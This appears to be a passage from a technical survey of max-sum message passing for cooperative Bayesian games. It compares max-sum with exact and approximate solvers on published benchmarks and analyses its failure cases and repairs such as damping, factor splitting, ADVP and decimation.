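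*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) adapts a version of alternating maximisation to robot teams whose actions and observations are deterministic, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the starting state. Alternating maximisation can also start from the policy that max-sum returns. This never lowers the value, and it guarantees an equilibrium even if the messages did not converge.

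### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability for each action of each type. It repeatedly samples joint policies from these probabilities, estimates their values, and shifts the probabilities towards the actions in the best samples. In one setting that Oliehoek and colleagues use, each round draws 100 joint policies, keeps the best 5, and moves the probabilities 20% of the way towards the action frequencies in those 5. In the game with places A and B, about 25 of the first 100 samples would have both agents at A, so the best 5 would all come from this group. Each agent's probability of choosing A would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 in the first round and reach about 0.95 after ten.

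With 50 rounds of 100 samples, 10 restarts and 300 simulated plays to estimate each value, the method takes 15 million simulated plays however many actions there are. With more actions, the same number of samples must cover a larger space. If there were 100 places, with a reward of 3 for meeting at A and 2 for meeting anywhere else, the first 100 samples would contain about one meeting, almost certainly not at A, and the probabilities would start to move towards the wrong place. The method does not guarantee the quality of its policy, or even that the policy is an equilibrium.

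### The continuation method

Blum, Shelton and Koller's continuation method finds equilibria of games in which players may have different payoffs, including games written as multi-agent influence diagrams. It first gives certain actions bonuses large enough to make the equilibrium obvious. It then gradually reduces the bonuses to zero and follows the equilibrium as it changes, computing the derivatives of the expected payoffs at each step.

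The equilibrium the method reaches depends on the bonuses. In the game above, giving each agent a bonus of 10 for choosing B makes B its best action whatever the other does. Both agents choosing B remains an equilibrium as the bonus shrinks to zero, and the method ends with a payoff of 2. If the bonus is for choosing A instead, the method ends with a payoff of 3.

The method uses the structure of the game to compute the derivatives faster, but it does so with exact inference on a tree of merged variables. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that their argument about variable elimination also applies here, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of types.

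## How does max-sum compare in solution quality and running time?

Almost all the direct evidence on cooperative Bayesian games comes from one set of experiments, which Oliehoek and colleagues reported in detail in 2011 and more briefly in 2012. When payoffs linked pairs of agents, max-sum found the best joint policy in every game where an exact method could confirm it, and it was faster than the other methods tested in all but the smallest games. When payoffs linked three agents, it usually missed the optimum, but by too little for their statistical test to detect. The evidence is weaker for large teams because nobody has computed the optimum for them.

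### The random games

Most of the tests use randomly generated games, made with a procedure adapted from Kok and Vlassis. It adds local payoff functions one at a time until every agent is linked to every other, directly or through others. Each function involves k agents, picked at random from those who take part in the fewest functions so far. Kok and Vlassis instead added a number of functions fixed in advance. Each payoff is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the probabilities of the local joint types are uniform random numbers scaled to add up to 1. Oliehoek and colleagues generated 1,000 games for each combination of settings.

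The stopping rule keeps these games sparse. With pairwise payoffs, the agents first pair off, then each gets a second link, and so on. Five agents need at least four links. If the odd agent out is linked to a random partner, the fourth link connects the whole team about two times in three, and the team is then a simple chain. In larger teams, most agents end up in two or three payoff functions. A team of 725 agents gets roughly 725 to 1,090 payoff functions, although it contains 262,450 pairs. The tests therefore provide little evidence about teams in which every agent affects every other.

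A sparse team can still have a difficult agent-type graph. For a chain of five agents with three types each, the graph has 22 independent cycles, so no theorem guarantees that max-sum finds the best policy. Its success there is an empirical finding.

Two other features of the generator matter less. First, payoffs drawn from a normal distribution almost never tie, so each game has a single best policy, which suits max-sum. Second, if the generator draws each local distribution separately, as the description suggests, the distributions for two payoff functions that share an agent will usually give that agent's types different probabilities, which is impossible in a real game. The comparison between solvers is still fair, because a factor contains only the product of a probability and a payoff, and consistent probabilities with rescaled payoffs could give the same products.

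### Payoffs between pairs of agents

Max-sum ran on the agent-type graph with 10 restarts, at most 25 iterations per restart, a random message order and a damping factor of 0.2. The tests compared it with variable elimination on the same graph, the branch-and-bound search BaGaBaB, alternating maximisation with 10 restarts, and two versions of the cross-entropy method. The slower version used the 15 million simulated plays described in the last section. The faster one drew 40 joint policies in each of 15 rounds and simulated 100 plays of each, a total of 600,000 plays over 10 restarts. Every solver had 5 seconds and 1 gigabyte of memory per game on a 2.67 GHz desktop processor.

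Oliehoek and colleagues varied one quantity at a time, with three actions and three types per agent, and five agents, as the default:

| What grows | Exact methods | Alternating maximisation and cross-entropy | Max-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | BaGaBaB stops at 4 agents; elimination goes further | Payoff falls behind max-sum's and running time rises | Matches the optimum wherever an exact method finds it |
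| Number of actions | Elimination slows down sharply | Fast cross-entropy takes about the same time, but its payoff drops sharply; the slow version never finishes | Running time rises only slightly |
| Number of types | Running time grows exponentially | Lower payoffs than max-sum's | Running time grows much more slowly |

Elimination was consistently faster than BaGaBaB, even though it can't make much use of type independence. In the 2012 paper, Oliehoek and colleagues also ran the continuation method, on only 30 games per setting but with 30 seconds for each, and it was much slower than the other methods. They could compare only running times because they used the method's original software, which doesn't output the value of the policy it finds.

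The treatment of timeouts puts the exact methods at a disadvantage. The comparison omits a solver's result for any setting in which it exceeded its limits on even one of the 1,000 games. For example, elimination has no result for six agents, although the trend suggests that it would have averaged less than 5 seconds. The results therefore show where a solver stops finishing every game within its limits, which is a stricter standard than where it usually finishes.

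Five seconds is also a short time for planning that happens before the agents act. An hour is 720 times as long, but it would let BaGaBaB handle about two more agents at best, because with three actions and three types, the computation needed to extend one partial policy can grow by a factor of 27 with each added agent. Extra time and memory could help elimination much more on a chain or ring of agents, because the time and memory needed for each step don't depend on the number of agents.

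Max-sum's speed advantage over the two approximate methods, alternating maximisation and the cross-entropy method, partly reflects how those methods were programmed. Oliehoek and colleagues attribute their poor scaling to a failure to exploit the independence in the games, but both methods could exploit it. In alternating maximisation, an agent could choose its best action for each type by adding up only the factors that contain that type, without a pass over all the team's joint types. The cross-entropy method could evaluate a policy exactly from the factors. For five agents in a chain with three types each, that takes 36 table look-ups, while the slower version simulated 300 plays to get a noisy estimate. Neither paper tests such versions. This does not affect the finding that max-sum gets better payoffs in small games.

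### Payoffs among three agents

With k = 3, elimination handled games with up to six agents on both the agent graph and the agent-type graph, and max-sum handled larger ones. The 2011 paper states that max-sum typically missed the optimum in these games. This seems to conflict with the 2012 paper, in which Oliehoek and colleagues call the k = 3 results "qualitatively similar" to the pairwise ones and write that max-sum found the optimum in all their experiments where it could be computed. They omit the details of the k = 3 tests for lack of space, so the 2011 paper's longer account is the better guide.

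Oliehoek and colleagues report that max-sum's payoff did not differ significantly from that of exact elimination. The smallest p-value was about 0.62, for six agents. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none, so 0.62 is no evidence of a difference. Alternating maximisation did significantly worse than the best methods (p below 0.05).

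This test is weaker than it sounds because elimination can't score below max-sum on any game, so every difference between them favors elimination. If max-sum missed the optimum in most of 1,000 games, a game-by-game comparison would find the shortfall overwhelmingly significant, however small it was. A p-value of 0.62 almost certainly means that the test compared the two averages as though they came from separate sets of games, which let variation between games hide the difference between the methods.

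If, for example, the value of the best policy varied between games with a standard deviation of 20% of its average, the two averages would have to differ by about 1.8% to reach significance, and a p-value of 0.62 would correspond to a gap of about 0.4%. The result is consistent with a small loss, and a loss under 1% would be acceptable in most applications. But the average and worst-case shortfalls would have been more informative than the p-value.

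### The agent graph against the agent-type graph

Oliehoek and colleagues also ran elimination and max-sum on all three factor graphs. On the joint-type graph, both methods scaled poorly with the number of agents. Elimination was no faster on the agent-type graph than on the agent graph, as they expected from their theorem about induced width, and was sometimes slightly slower. With pairwise payoffs, the choice of graph did not significantly affect the payoff max-sum achieved, but it greatly affected the running time. When payoffs involved three agents, max-sum also achieved lower and more erratic payoffs on the agent graph than on the agent-type graph.

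For the largest test they gave each agent four actions and four types, used pairwise payoffs and allowed 30 seconds per game. Max-sum on the agent graph reached 50 agents. On the agent-type graph it reached 725, where it ran out of memory. (The conclusions of both papers give the figure as 750, but the largest game described in the experiments has 725 agents.)

The gap comes from the sizes of the tables. Each iteration needs 131,072 table look-ups per linked pair on the agent graph, but only 512 on the agent-type graph. A team of 50 has roughly 50 to 75 linked pairs, so ten restarts of 25 iterations on the agent graph would take 1.6 to 2.5 billion look-ups, which could easily use up 30 seconds on the processor used in the experiments. The same run on the agent-type graph for 725 agents takes at most about 140 million look-ups.

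Memory was an odd limit, because the contributions for 725 agents amount to fewer than 300,000 numbers, or a little over 2 megabytes of the 1 gigabyte allowed. The way the software stored the game and its messages must have used the rest, so better software could probably handle much larger teams.

Nobody knows the optimum for games of this size, so Oliehoek and colleagues judge quality by the total payoff, which rose at about the same rate as the number of payoff functions. They take this to mean that quality did not decline as teams grew. That seems right, but it doesn't show that quality was high, because a method that always lost a tenth of the best value would produce the same steady growth.

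For teams of up to 50 agents, there is better evidence that the agent-type graph loses little value, because its payoffs were close to those on the agent graph. Max-sum searches differently on the two graphs and has different weaknesses on each, so we would expect some gap in payoffs if the agent-type graph were losing much value. Weiss and Freeman's guarantee is stronger on the agent graph, where it can cover changes to many agents' policies at once in a sparse team.

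Beyond 50 agents, an upper bound from the linear relaxation or from bounded max-sum would have helped in judging solution quality. Oliehoek and colleagues mention convergent message passing and bounded max-sum as possible extensions, but they did not compute bounds for the large games. They did not use the convergent variants because ordinary max-sum worked well in their tests.

### Generalised firefighting

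Real payoffs usually have patterns that random ones lack, so Oliehoek and colleagues tested a more realistic problem, with houses and firefighters scattered at random over a square. Each agent can fight fire at any of its nearest houses and observes some of them, but at most k agents may have the same house among their options. An agent sees flames with probability 0.2 at a house that isn't burning, 0.5 at fire level 1 and 0.8 at any higher level. A house at fire level x lowers the team's payoff by x × 0.7^m when m agents fight the fire there. Every solver had 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory.

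All the methods found policies of equal value in every setting, so only the running times differed:

- When the number of actions grew, all the approximate methods coped, and max-sum was the fastest.
- When the number of agents grew, with four types each, only max-sum scaled well.
- When the number of observed houses grew, max-sum slowed down exponentially but remained much faster than the other approximate methods. Each extra house doubles an agent's types, which quadruples the number of factors for a payoff between two agents and multiplies it by eight for a payoff among three.
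- When k grew, max-sum slowed down too, but if there were many houses per agent, the slowdown was much milder than the exponential worst case. Few houses then had k agents within reach, so few payoff functions reached their maximum size.

Oliehoek and colleagues present the equal values as a sign that max-sum's speed doesn't reduce solution quality. This is weak evidence because the agents had little to coordinate. In most tests there were 1.2 houses for every option an agent had, so on average only 0.83 agents could reach each house. Many agents could therefore reach houses that no other agent could.

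Overlap also loses little value. The first agent at a house removes 30% of the penalty for that house, and the second removes another 21%. Two agents who go to the same fire instead of splitting up between two equally fierce ones therefore still achieve 85% of the reduction they could have. In the two-firefighter game, by contrast, leaving the burning house empty can reduce the team's payoff by a third or more. When every method gets the same value on a problem like this, the most likely reason is that the problem is easy.

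The test on k included a denser version with four agents, three options per agent and six houses, or half a house per option. This is closer to a real coordination problem, but it is very small. There is no published test in which many agents with private information compete for few targets and the optimum, or a good bound on it, is known.

### Recent tests without private information

No later study seems to have compared these solvers on games with private types. The nearest recent evidence concerns distributed constraint optimisation problems (DCOPs), where the agents have no private types. *Distributed Constraint Optimization via Online Learning and Iterative Pricing* (Zilberstein, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared methods based on regret matching with several established DCOP solvers, including three kinds of local search and Max-sum ADVP, a variant of max-sum that passes messages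 in alternating directions and takes the agents' current choices into account. In regret matching, each agent keeps a running total of how much better off it would have been with each alternative, and chooses among them in proportion to their positive totals.

The first test was graph colouring with three colours, on 60 random graphs of 10 to 100 nodes. Each solver ran ten times on each graph, for up to 30 seconds. The regret-matching methods did as well as or better than every established solver except DSA, a simple local search in which each agent switches to a better option with a fixed probability. Tuned max-sum therefore had no advantage here, and DSA, which resembles alternating maximisation, did better than it, the reverse of the ranking in the random Bayesian games. One likely reason is that colours are interchangeable, so a colouring problem has many equally good solutions and max-sum's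 beliefs tend to tie, whereas the random games almost never have ties.

The second test was a scheduling problem for 60 simulated Earth-observing satellites, modelled on a NASA flight demonstration planned for 2027. Each of 20 instances covered six hours and asked for images of some of the world's largest cities. Zilberstein and colleagues split the problem in two. A DCOP solver assigns each request to a satellite, and each satellite then works out which of its requests it can actually fit in, given its memory, its movements and its contacts with the ground. If a satellite fails to schedule a request, the price of giving it that request goes up, and the process repeats for up to 25 rounds. They call this iterative pricing. They compared it with constraint generation, which only forbids combinations that have already failed, and with an earlier method that divides the problem geographically:

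| Method | Requests fulfilled | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative pricing with the best regret-matching variant | 99.2% | 1,331,750 |
| Geographical division | 87.0% | 84,180 |
| Constraint generation with the best solver for it | 86.7% | 696,087 |

With iterative pricing, all the regret-matching methods fulfilled more than 90% of requests, while all the established solvers, including max-sum, fulfilled less than 90%. All the solvers except max-sum and DSA did significantly better with pricing than with constraint generation.

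This does not show that max-sum is bad at maximising sums. In the paper's formulation, iterative pricing splits the assignment problem into one small problem per request, and the best answer to each is the satellite with the lowest price. All prices are zero in the first round, so every satellite that can see a city is tied. The results therefore depend on how a solver chooses among near-equal options and how quickly its choices respond to the prices. Regret matching picks at random in proportion to past regrets, which spreads the requests over the satellites. Max-sum has no comparable mechanism, and changing how fast the prices rose barely affected its results.

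The satellite problem also differs from a cooperative Bayesian game, because the satellites have no private types and must exchange their messages by radio, but the way max-sum was tuned is still relevant. Zilberstein and colleagues tuned its damping separately for each problem and settled on 0.8 for colouring and 0.5 for the satellites, whereas Oliehoek and colleagues report a single setting of 0.2 for all their games. With similar tuning, max-sum might have come closer to the optimum when payoffs linked three agents, but nobody has published that test.

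## Where does max-sum fail, and what repairs have been tried?

Max-sum can fail on a game small enough to check by hand, with two agents, two types and two actions. Damping, splitting factors and several other repairs make the messages more stable, and on problems without private types they often give much better answers. None of them helps much when a payoff involves many agents or when each agent has a huge number of types.

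### A matching game with one exception

The game is CHSH, in which two agents each answer yes or no. Their answers must match unless both agents have type 1, in which case they must differ. All four joint types are equally likely.

Let x₀ and x₁ be agent 1's answers for its two types, and y₀ and y₁ agent 2's. The four factors have the conditions x₀ = y₀, y₀ = x₁, x₁ ≠ y₁ and y₁ = x₀, and each contributes ¼ when its condition holds. The first three conditions together imply x₀ ≠ y₁, which violates the fourth. Of the sixteen joint policies, eight violate one condition and are worth ¾, and the other eight violate three and are worth ¼.

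Messages that start at zero leave all four beliefs tied, for the reason given in the section on guarantees. Breaking the ties at random wins half the time on average.

Breaking the ties at random ten times and keeping the best policy would almost certainly find one worth ¾. This works less well in larger games. Suppose the agents play one of twenty copies of this game, picked at random, and both know which copy it is. Random tie-breaking solves each copy with probability ½, so it solves all twenty about once in a million tries. The best of ten tries would be worth about 0.59 on average.

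### Adding a small bonus

Farinelli and colleagues proposed the usual remedy for ties, which is to add a tiny preference among the options. Suppose agent 1 gets a small bonus ε for answering yes when it has type 0. The best joint policy with x₀ = yes is now worth ¾ + ε and the best with x₀ = no is still worth ¾, so the true advantage of yes is ε.

We can again record each message as a gap, the number for yes minus the number for no. If a small gap g enters a matching factor from one side, the best total on the other side is ¼ + g for yes (both say yes) and ¼ for no (both say no), so g comes out unchanged. The factor for two agents of type 1 reverses the gap's sign. Its best total is ¼ for yes and ¼ + g for no, so −g comes out.

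At the start, x₀ sends +ε both ways round the cycle. Each copy passes through all four factors, one of which reverses its sign, and both return as −ε in the fourth iteration. The belief gap of x₀ is now ε − ε − ε = −ε. From then on x₀ sends ε − ε = 0 each way, so four iterations later the returning gaps are 0 and the belief gap is back at +ε. All the belief gaps follow a pattern that repeats every eight iterations:

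| Iteration | x₀ | y₀ and y₁ | x₁ | Value of decoded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | +ε | +ε | 0 | ¾ + ε |
| 3 | +ε | 0 | 0 | ½ + ε on average |
| 4 | −ε | 0 | 0 | ½ on average |
| 5–6 | −ε | −ε | 0 | ¾ |
| 7 | −ε | 0 | 0 | ½ on average |
| 8 | +ε | 0 | 0 | ½ + ε on average |

The first iteration already gives the best policy here, so a planner who keeps the best policy found so far does well. Using the final policy instead may give one worth ¼.

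Damping stops the swings but gives the wrong answer. Let h be the gap that x₀ sends each way once the messages have settled. It returns as −h, so h = ε − h, which gives h = ε/2. The belief gap of x₀ is then ε − ε/2 − ε/2 = 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for the other three variables. With λ = ½ on the factors' messages, the belief gap of x₀ develops like this:

| Iteration | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | Limit |
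|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | +ε | −ε | +ε | −ε | +ε | none |
| λ = ½ | +ε | +0.88ε | −0.27ε | −0.47ε | +0.14ε | 0 |

The run converges, but to four ties, which is where the game without the bonus began.

This also happens outside the CHSH game. *Separate but equal* (Cohen, Rachmut and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs with a single cycle on which max-sum oscillates. It proves that if the run falls into its repeating pattern at once, the messages tie at regular intervals whatever small bonuses we add. The tied totals are sums of the same table entries and bonuses in a different order, so the bonuses can't separate them. If the run takes a few iterations to reach the pattern, whether the messages tie depends on what the run added before then.

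They also measured how often ties occur. For each combination of cycle length and number of actions, they collected 100 random problems on which max-sum oscillated, with costs of up to 100 and random bonuses between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. On average, about half of the problems produced tied messages, and in some settings nearly all produced tied beliefs. These counts exclude problems on which max-sum converges, where the bonuses do work.

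### Cycles with conflicting demands

Max-sum fails on the CHSH game because the game's requirements conflict around a cycle. Conflict of this kind is common. If two agents have two actions each and random payoffs, and each factor is equally likely to favour matching or differing actions, the chance that some renaming of the actions removes every conflict is 2 to the power −(T−1)², where T is the number of types per agent. That is 1 in 2 with two types, 1 in 16 with three and 1 in 512 with four.

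Yet max-sum found the best policy in every random pairwise game where Oliehoek and colleagues could check the result, so conflict alone can't be enough to cause failure. The individual variables' preferences matter too. When max-sum oscillates on a single cycle, the run corresponds to a pattern in which each variable switches its action on every lap. This pattern satisfies every factor, but it uses each variable's worse action half the time. In the CHSH game neither action is better in itself, so switching doesn't lower the pattern's value.

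A bonus of size β on x₀ = yes stops the oscillation when β exceeds ½, because the best consistent policy earns ¾ + β on every lap, while the switching pattern earns 1 + β/2 on average. This threshold equals the most that the two factors touching x₀ can contribute together. In a typical agent-type graph, some actions are much better than others whatever the partner does, and a few likely joint types account for most of the value. This probably explains much of max-sum's success on random games, and it suggests that max-sum is more likely to fail on games with interchangeable options.

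### Evidence counted more than once

When a graph has several cycles, costs are also duplicated as messages travel. Zivan and colleagues trace one cost through a figure-of-eight graph, in which two cycles share a variable. The shared variable copies each cost it receives to three other factors. A cost A that leaves one factor returns in a message containing 3A, and after another round in one containing 9A.

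Copying is heavier in an agent-type graph. For two linked agents with four types each, the sums roughly triple at every iteration. After ten iterations, a factor's message is a sum of 29,524 table entries, although the graph has only 16 tables. The first iteration contributed 19,683 of those entries.

Counting everything twice would do no harm, because doubling every total does not change which one is largest. The problem is that two thirds of the final sum consists of entries picked in the first iteration, when each factor chooses its best entry with no information about the other factors. These picks may imply different actions for the same variable in different copies.

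An odd result about message loss supports this explanation, since fewer messages mean fewer copies. When Zivan, Rachmut and colleagues deleted messages at random in *Effect of Asynchronous Execution and Imperfect Communication on Max-sum Belief Propagation*, ordinary max-sum found better solutions the more messages they deleted.

### Damping

Damping slows the copying. If a variable passes each number on to three factors, the size of the sum grows each iteration by a factor of λ + 3(1 − λ). That also fixes the long-run share of the sum that dates from the first iteration:

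| Damping factor λ | Growth per iteration | Share from first iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 17% |

The setting of 0.2 that Oliehoek and colleagues used therefore does little to reduce double counting. The table is a rough guide because its figures count entries without measuring their influence on the choice, and a factor limits how much of an incoming gap it passes on.

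Cohen, Galiki and Zivan (2020) ran the main experiments in *Governing convergence of Max-sum on DCOPs through damping and splitting*. They generated 50 problems of each kind, ran every algorithm for 5,000 iterations, and recorded the current solution and the best one so far. The comparison algorithms were ordinary max-sum, bounded max-sum, the directed variant Max-sum ADVP and the local search algorithm DSA. In every problem, each cost depends on two agents and no agent has private information.

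| Problem | Set-up | Best solution found with damping |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 or 100 agents, 10 options; 10% or 70% of pairs linked | Better than every rival at λ = 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Scale-free network | 50 agents, 10 options; a few agents have many links | Same pattern as on random problems |
| Meeting scheduling | 90 agents, 20 meetings, 20 time slots | Better than DSA at λ = 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Graph colouring | 50 agents, 3 colours; 5% of pairs linked | λ = 0.5 and 0.7 better than DSA, λ = 0.9 not |

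At every damping level, the best solution damped max-sum found was better on average than ordinary max-sum's, and the difference was statistically significant at the 1% level. On the random problems, bounded max-sum did about as poorly as ordinary max-sum.

Most damped runs had not converged after 5,000 iterations. On random problems with 100 agents, a damped run's current solution was worse than DSA's, but the best solution it had found was better. Cohen, Galiki and Zivan conclude that damping helps by making the search explore good solutions, and that convergence is not the aim. The colouring results fit this view, since runs with λ = 0.9 quickly settled into a small repeating pattern and missed solutions that the more varied runs with 0.5 and 0.7 found.

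In earlier studies, the best damping factor was 0.45 for decoding signals in a communication channel, about 0.5 for the fastest convergence on logical satisfiability problems, and 0.8 for convergence on other problems. One test on DCOPs used 0.5 and found that damped max-sum performed worse than standard local search.

Heavy damping also slows max-sum. Suppose a variable receives a cost of 100 for some action at every iteration and has to pass it on. After k iterations the damped message contains 100 × (1 − λᵏ). If a later choice depends on whether that cost exceeds 99, the message takes 7 iterations to pass 99 at λ = 0.5 and 44 at λ = 0.9. Cohen, Galiki and Zivan use an example like this to prove that damping slows max-sum even on a tree, although damped max-sum still finds the best solution there.

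### Why damping works

Researchers have tried to explain these results in two ways. *Message-Passing Algorithms* (2010), by Ruozzi and Tatikonda, derives damping from bounds built by splitting factors. Updating the messages around one variable at a time never makes the bound worse. Updating all n variables at once can make it worse, but averaging the n separate updates can't, because of how the bound curves. In that average, each message keeps a share (n − 1)/n of its old value, which is damping with λ = 1 − 1/n. For two agents with four types each, n is 8 and λ is 0.875. This argument guarantees that the bound doesn't get worse, but it guarantees nothing about the decoded policy.

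Zaed, Lev and Zivan (2025), in *Insights Regarding the Success of Damping in Improving Belief Propagation*, worked out how often damped max-sum counts each table entry. On a chain, damped messages converge to the same values as undamped ones. On a single cycle, the count of each entry grows roughly linearly, whatever the damping factor. In their simulations of cycles where undamped max-sum would oscillate, the damped beliefs of all the actions in the repeating pattern converge to the same number, as in the CHSH game.

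They also prove that damping is unnecessary on any graph where max-sum picks the best solution's entries from the first iteration. From this they conclude that damping works by reducing the effect of the early iterations, before the messages agree. The theorem shows only where damping is unnecessary, not why it helps elsewhere. Still, the conclusion fits the copying arithmetic above and is compatible with the earlier finding about wandering, since damping weakens the initial picks and the run can then move among better solutions.

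Neither explanation gives a way to choose λ for a new problem, so in practice one can try several values and keep the best policy from all the runs.

### Splitting factors

Splitting replaces each factor with two factors on the same variables, whose tables add up to the original. This preserves the total for every assignment but changes the messages. A variable sends each new factor the combined messages from all its other factors, while each entry in the new factor's table is only half its original value. The incoming messages therefore have more weight relative to the table, and variables change action sooner. In a four-variable version of the delay example above, splitting one factor cuts the wait at λ = 0.9 from 44 iterations to 7.

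Splitting adds cycles and doubles the number of factor messages. For two linked agents with four types each, the number of independent cycles rises from 9 to 25.

Cohen, Galiki and Zivan compared several ways of dividing the tables, in runs of 2,000 iterations. Without damping, splitting improved on ordinary max-sum, but DSA still found much better solutions. Combined with λ = 0.9, the results depended on the division:

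| Division of each table | Behaviour with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Converged within a few tens of iterations to good solutions |
| Each entry divided at random, 40% to 60% | Almost as fast, with somewhat better solutions |
| 95% and 5% | Wandered more; after about 500 iterations, better than both on random problems |

A very uneven random division, anywhere from 0 to 100%, never converged on the sparse random problems. The 40–60% division gave the best solutions for scheduling meetings, and the 95–5% division usually gave the best solutions on the other problems.

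Fast convergence is the main attraction when nobody can keep track of the best solution found so far, as in a network of devices that see only their neighbours. It matters less for a planner in a cooperative Bayesian game, which can quickly compute the value of each decoded policy, but it would still allow more restarts in the same time.

Splitting does nothing for the CHSH game. Each half-table's best entry is ⅛ for either answer, so every message still ties.

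### Making the choices in order

Another family of repairs removes the cycles by sending messages in one direction at a time. In 2012, Roie Zivan and Hilla Peled proposed arranging all the nodes in an order and letting messages flow only forwards, as Zivan, Rachmut and colleagues recount. Without cycles, the messages settle after a number of steps proportional to the size of the graph. The algorithm then reverses the order so that information also flows the other way, and continues alternating between the two directions.

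One-way messages can still leave ties, so after a few phases the variables also send their currently chosen values. A factor that receives a value computes its message for that value alone. This is called value propagation, and the full method is Max-sum ADVP. In the CHSH game, this breaks the ties immediately. Agent 1 picks any answer for type 0, and agent 2 copies it for both of its types. Agent 1's answer for type 1 must then match one of agent 2's answers and differ from the other. Because those answers are the same, it can meet only one of the two requirements, and the result is worth ¾.

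In the experiments of Cohen, Galiki and Zivan, ADVP gave better final solutions than damping with λ = 0.5 or 0.7 on the 50-agent random problems. It did about as well as λ = 0.9 when few agents were linked, and worse when many were. The best solutions found during damped runs were significantly better than ADVP's. Fixing choices early is a drawback because messages computed only from the partner's present choice can't lead to an improvement that requires both agents to change. Later variants, which start value propagation at different times or apply it only in some phases, eventually reached better solutions than ADVP, but more slowly than damping with split factors.

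*Improving Max-Sum through Decimation to Solve Loopy Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2017) uses a related idea, decimation, which runs max-sum for a while, fixes one variable at the value with the highest belief, and continues on the smaller problem. Each fixed variable removes cycles. For two linked agents with four types each, fixing agent 1's actions one at a time reduces the number of independent cycles from 9 to 6, then 3, then 0, and max-sum is exact on the remaining problem. However, decimation never corrects a poor early choice. In the CHSH game with its small bonus, a damped belief can have the wrong sign when the first variable is fixed, though the loss there is only ε.

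After an ordinary max-sum run on a cooperative Bayesian game, a planner could fix the action with the clearest belief, update, and repeat, all with very little extra computation. This keeps tied choices consistent, as do the one-by-one choices that Kok and Vlassis describe.

### Damping factors tuned by neural networks

Using one damping factor for every edge and every iteration is crude. *Deep Attentive Belief Propagation* (Deng, Kong and colleagues, 2022) uses neural networks that take the current messages at each iteration and compute a damping factor for each edge and a weight for each message that a variable adds up. The networks train on the problem they are solving, by reducing a smoothed version of the solution's cost, so they need no solved examples.

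The weights may matter as much as the damping. When a variable adds three incoming messages, each with a weight of one third, the sum no longer triples. This resembles the weighted versions of max-sum in the section on guarantees, except that the networks choose weights to get good solutions rather than for a proof. Zaed, Lev and Zivan describe the results as a further improvement on fixed damping, but note that the tuned values do not explain why damping works. The method also requires training a network for every problem, which removes part of max-sum's speed advantage.

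### Late and lost messages

Late and lost messages are a problem only when agents run max-sum between themselves, for example over a radio network. Each agent can then either wait for messages from all its neighbours before each update or update whenever a message arrives. Waiting keeps the algorithm the same as on a single computer, but one lost message would make an agent wait forever.

When agents update as soon as a message arrives, they mix old and new information. Zivan, Rachmut and colleagues show that, with message delays, ordinary max-sum may leave its best repeating pattern after reaching it, so it loses a property that its analysis on graphs with cycles relies on. They also prove that heavy damping removes most of the difference delays make, because old entries shrink to almost nothing and it hardly matters that some branches of the calculation are older than others. If a damped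 run reaches a consistent pattern, it stays there.

Their experiments used problems with 50 agents, random delays, and loss rates of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%:

| Version | Effect of delays | Effect of lost messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max-sum | Small on most problems; better solutions on graph colouring | Better solutions |
| Damped, λ = 0.9 | Almost none | Worse solutions as losses grow, except on colouring |
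| Damped and split 40–60% | Slower convergence, same quality | Almost none, even at 90% |

For the two damped versions, solution quality depended mainly on how many messages the agents had received in total, and hardly at all on how late those messages were. On densely linked problems, damping alone reached better solutions than the split version when few messages were lost.

### Which findings should carry over to agent-type graphs

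Nearly all these experiments used DCOPs. When payoffs link pairs of agents, an agent-type graph is mathematically a DCOP, because max-sum does not use the fact that several variables belong to the same agent. Results that depend only on the graph and its tables therefore apply directly to agent-type graphs. The clearest example is the ties on single cycles, since the graph for two agents with two types each is a single cycle.

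The benefit of damping should carry over too, because the double counting is the same and the graphs are about as dense as the benchmarks. In the random problems with 50 agents, a variable touches about 5 factors at the lower density and 34 at the higher one, and damping with λ = 0.9 did well at both densities. For an agent in the middle of a row, each variable touches 8 factors if everyone has four types and 34 if everyone has seventeen.

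A damping factor of 0.9 may not be the best setting for Bayesian games. In the benchmarks, all the tables in a problem have costs of similar size. In a Bayesian game, each table's entries are multiplied by the probability of its joint type, so a few likely joint types can matter far more than the rest. One dominant factor can cut a cycle by itself, as in the firefighting game. Games like that may need little damping, and heavy damping would only slow max-sum down. A message damped at 0.9 has moved only 93% of the way to a fixed target after 25 iterations, the limit Oliehoek and colleagues set, and messages several steps away lag much further behind. A fair test would need a few hundred iterations per run.

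On colouring problems, the heaviest damping did worse than moderate damping. The same may happen in games where agents must avoid each other, such as firefighters who should spread out over equally urgent houses, because these games also have many equally good solutions.

The DCOP experiments all used pairwise costs, so they do not show how these repairs perform when payoffs depend on three or more agents. Max-sum usually missed the optimum on Bayesian games with such payoffs, so a test of the repairs would be most useful there.

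### Costs that no repair removes

The work of computing a factor's messages grows exponentially with k, the number of variables in the factor's scope. *A Generic Approach for Accelerating Belief Propagation based DCOP Algorithms* (2019) speeds up the search for the best joint action with branch and bound, which skips groups of joint actions that can't beat the best one found so far. Zivan, Rachmut and colleagues note that such methods reduce the work but leave it exponential in k.

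Private information makes this worse. With four actions and four types per agent, a payoff among k agents needs 16ᵏ table entries, which is about 16.8 million for six agents and 4.3 billion for eight. Skipping parts of a search doesn't help if the tables are too large to fill in.

The number of types is the other limit. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types. One payoff between two such agents produces about a million factors, which a computer can still handle. If each agent makes twenty observations, the payoff produces about 1.1 trillion factors.

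Damping also becomes harder to use as the number of types grows. With four types per agent, λ = 0.9 held the growth of the sums to a factor of 1.2 per iteration. With 1,024 types, each variable passes every number it receives on to 1,023 other factors, so λ would have to be about 0.9998 to hold growth to the same rate. A message would then need roughly 5,000 iterations to cover two thirds of the distance to a fixed target, and each iteration would take about 34 million table look-ups for a single pair of agents with four actions each.

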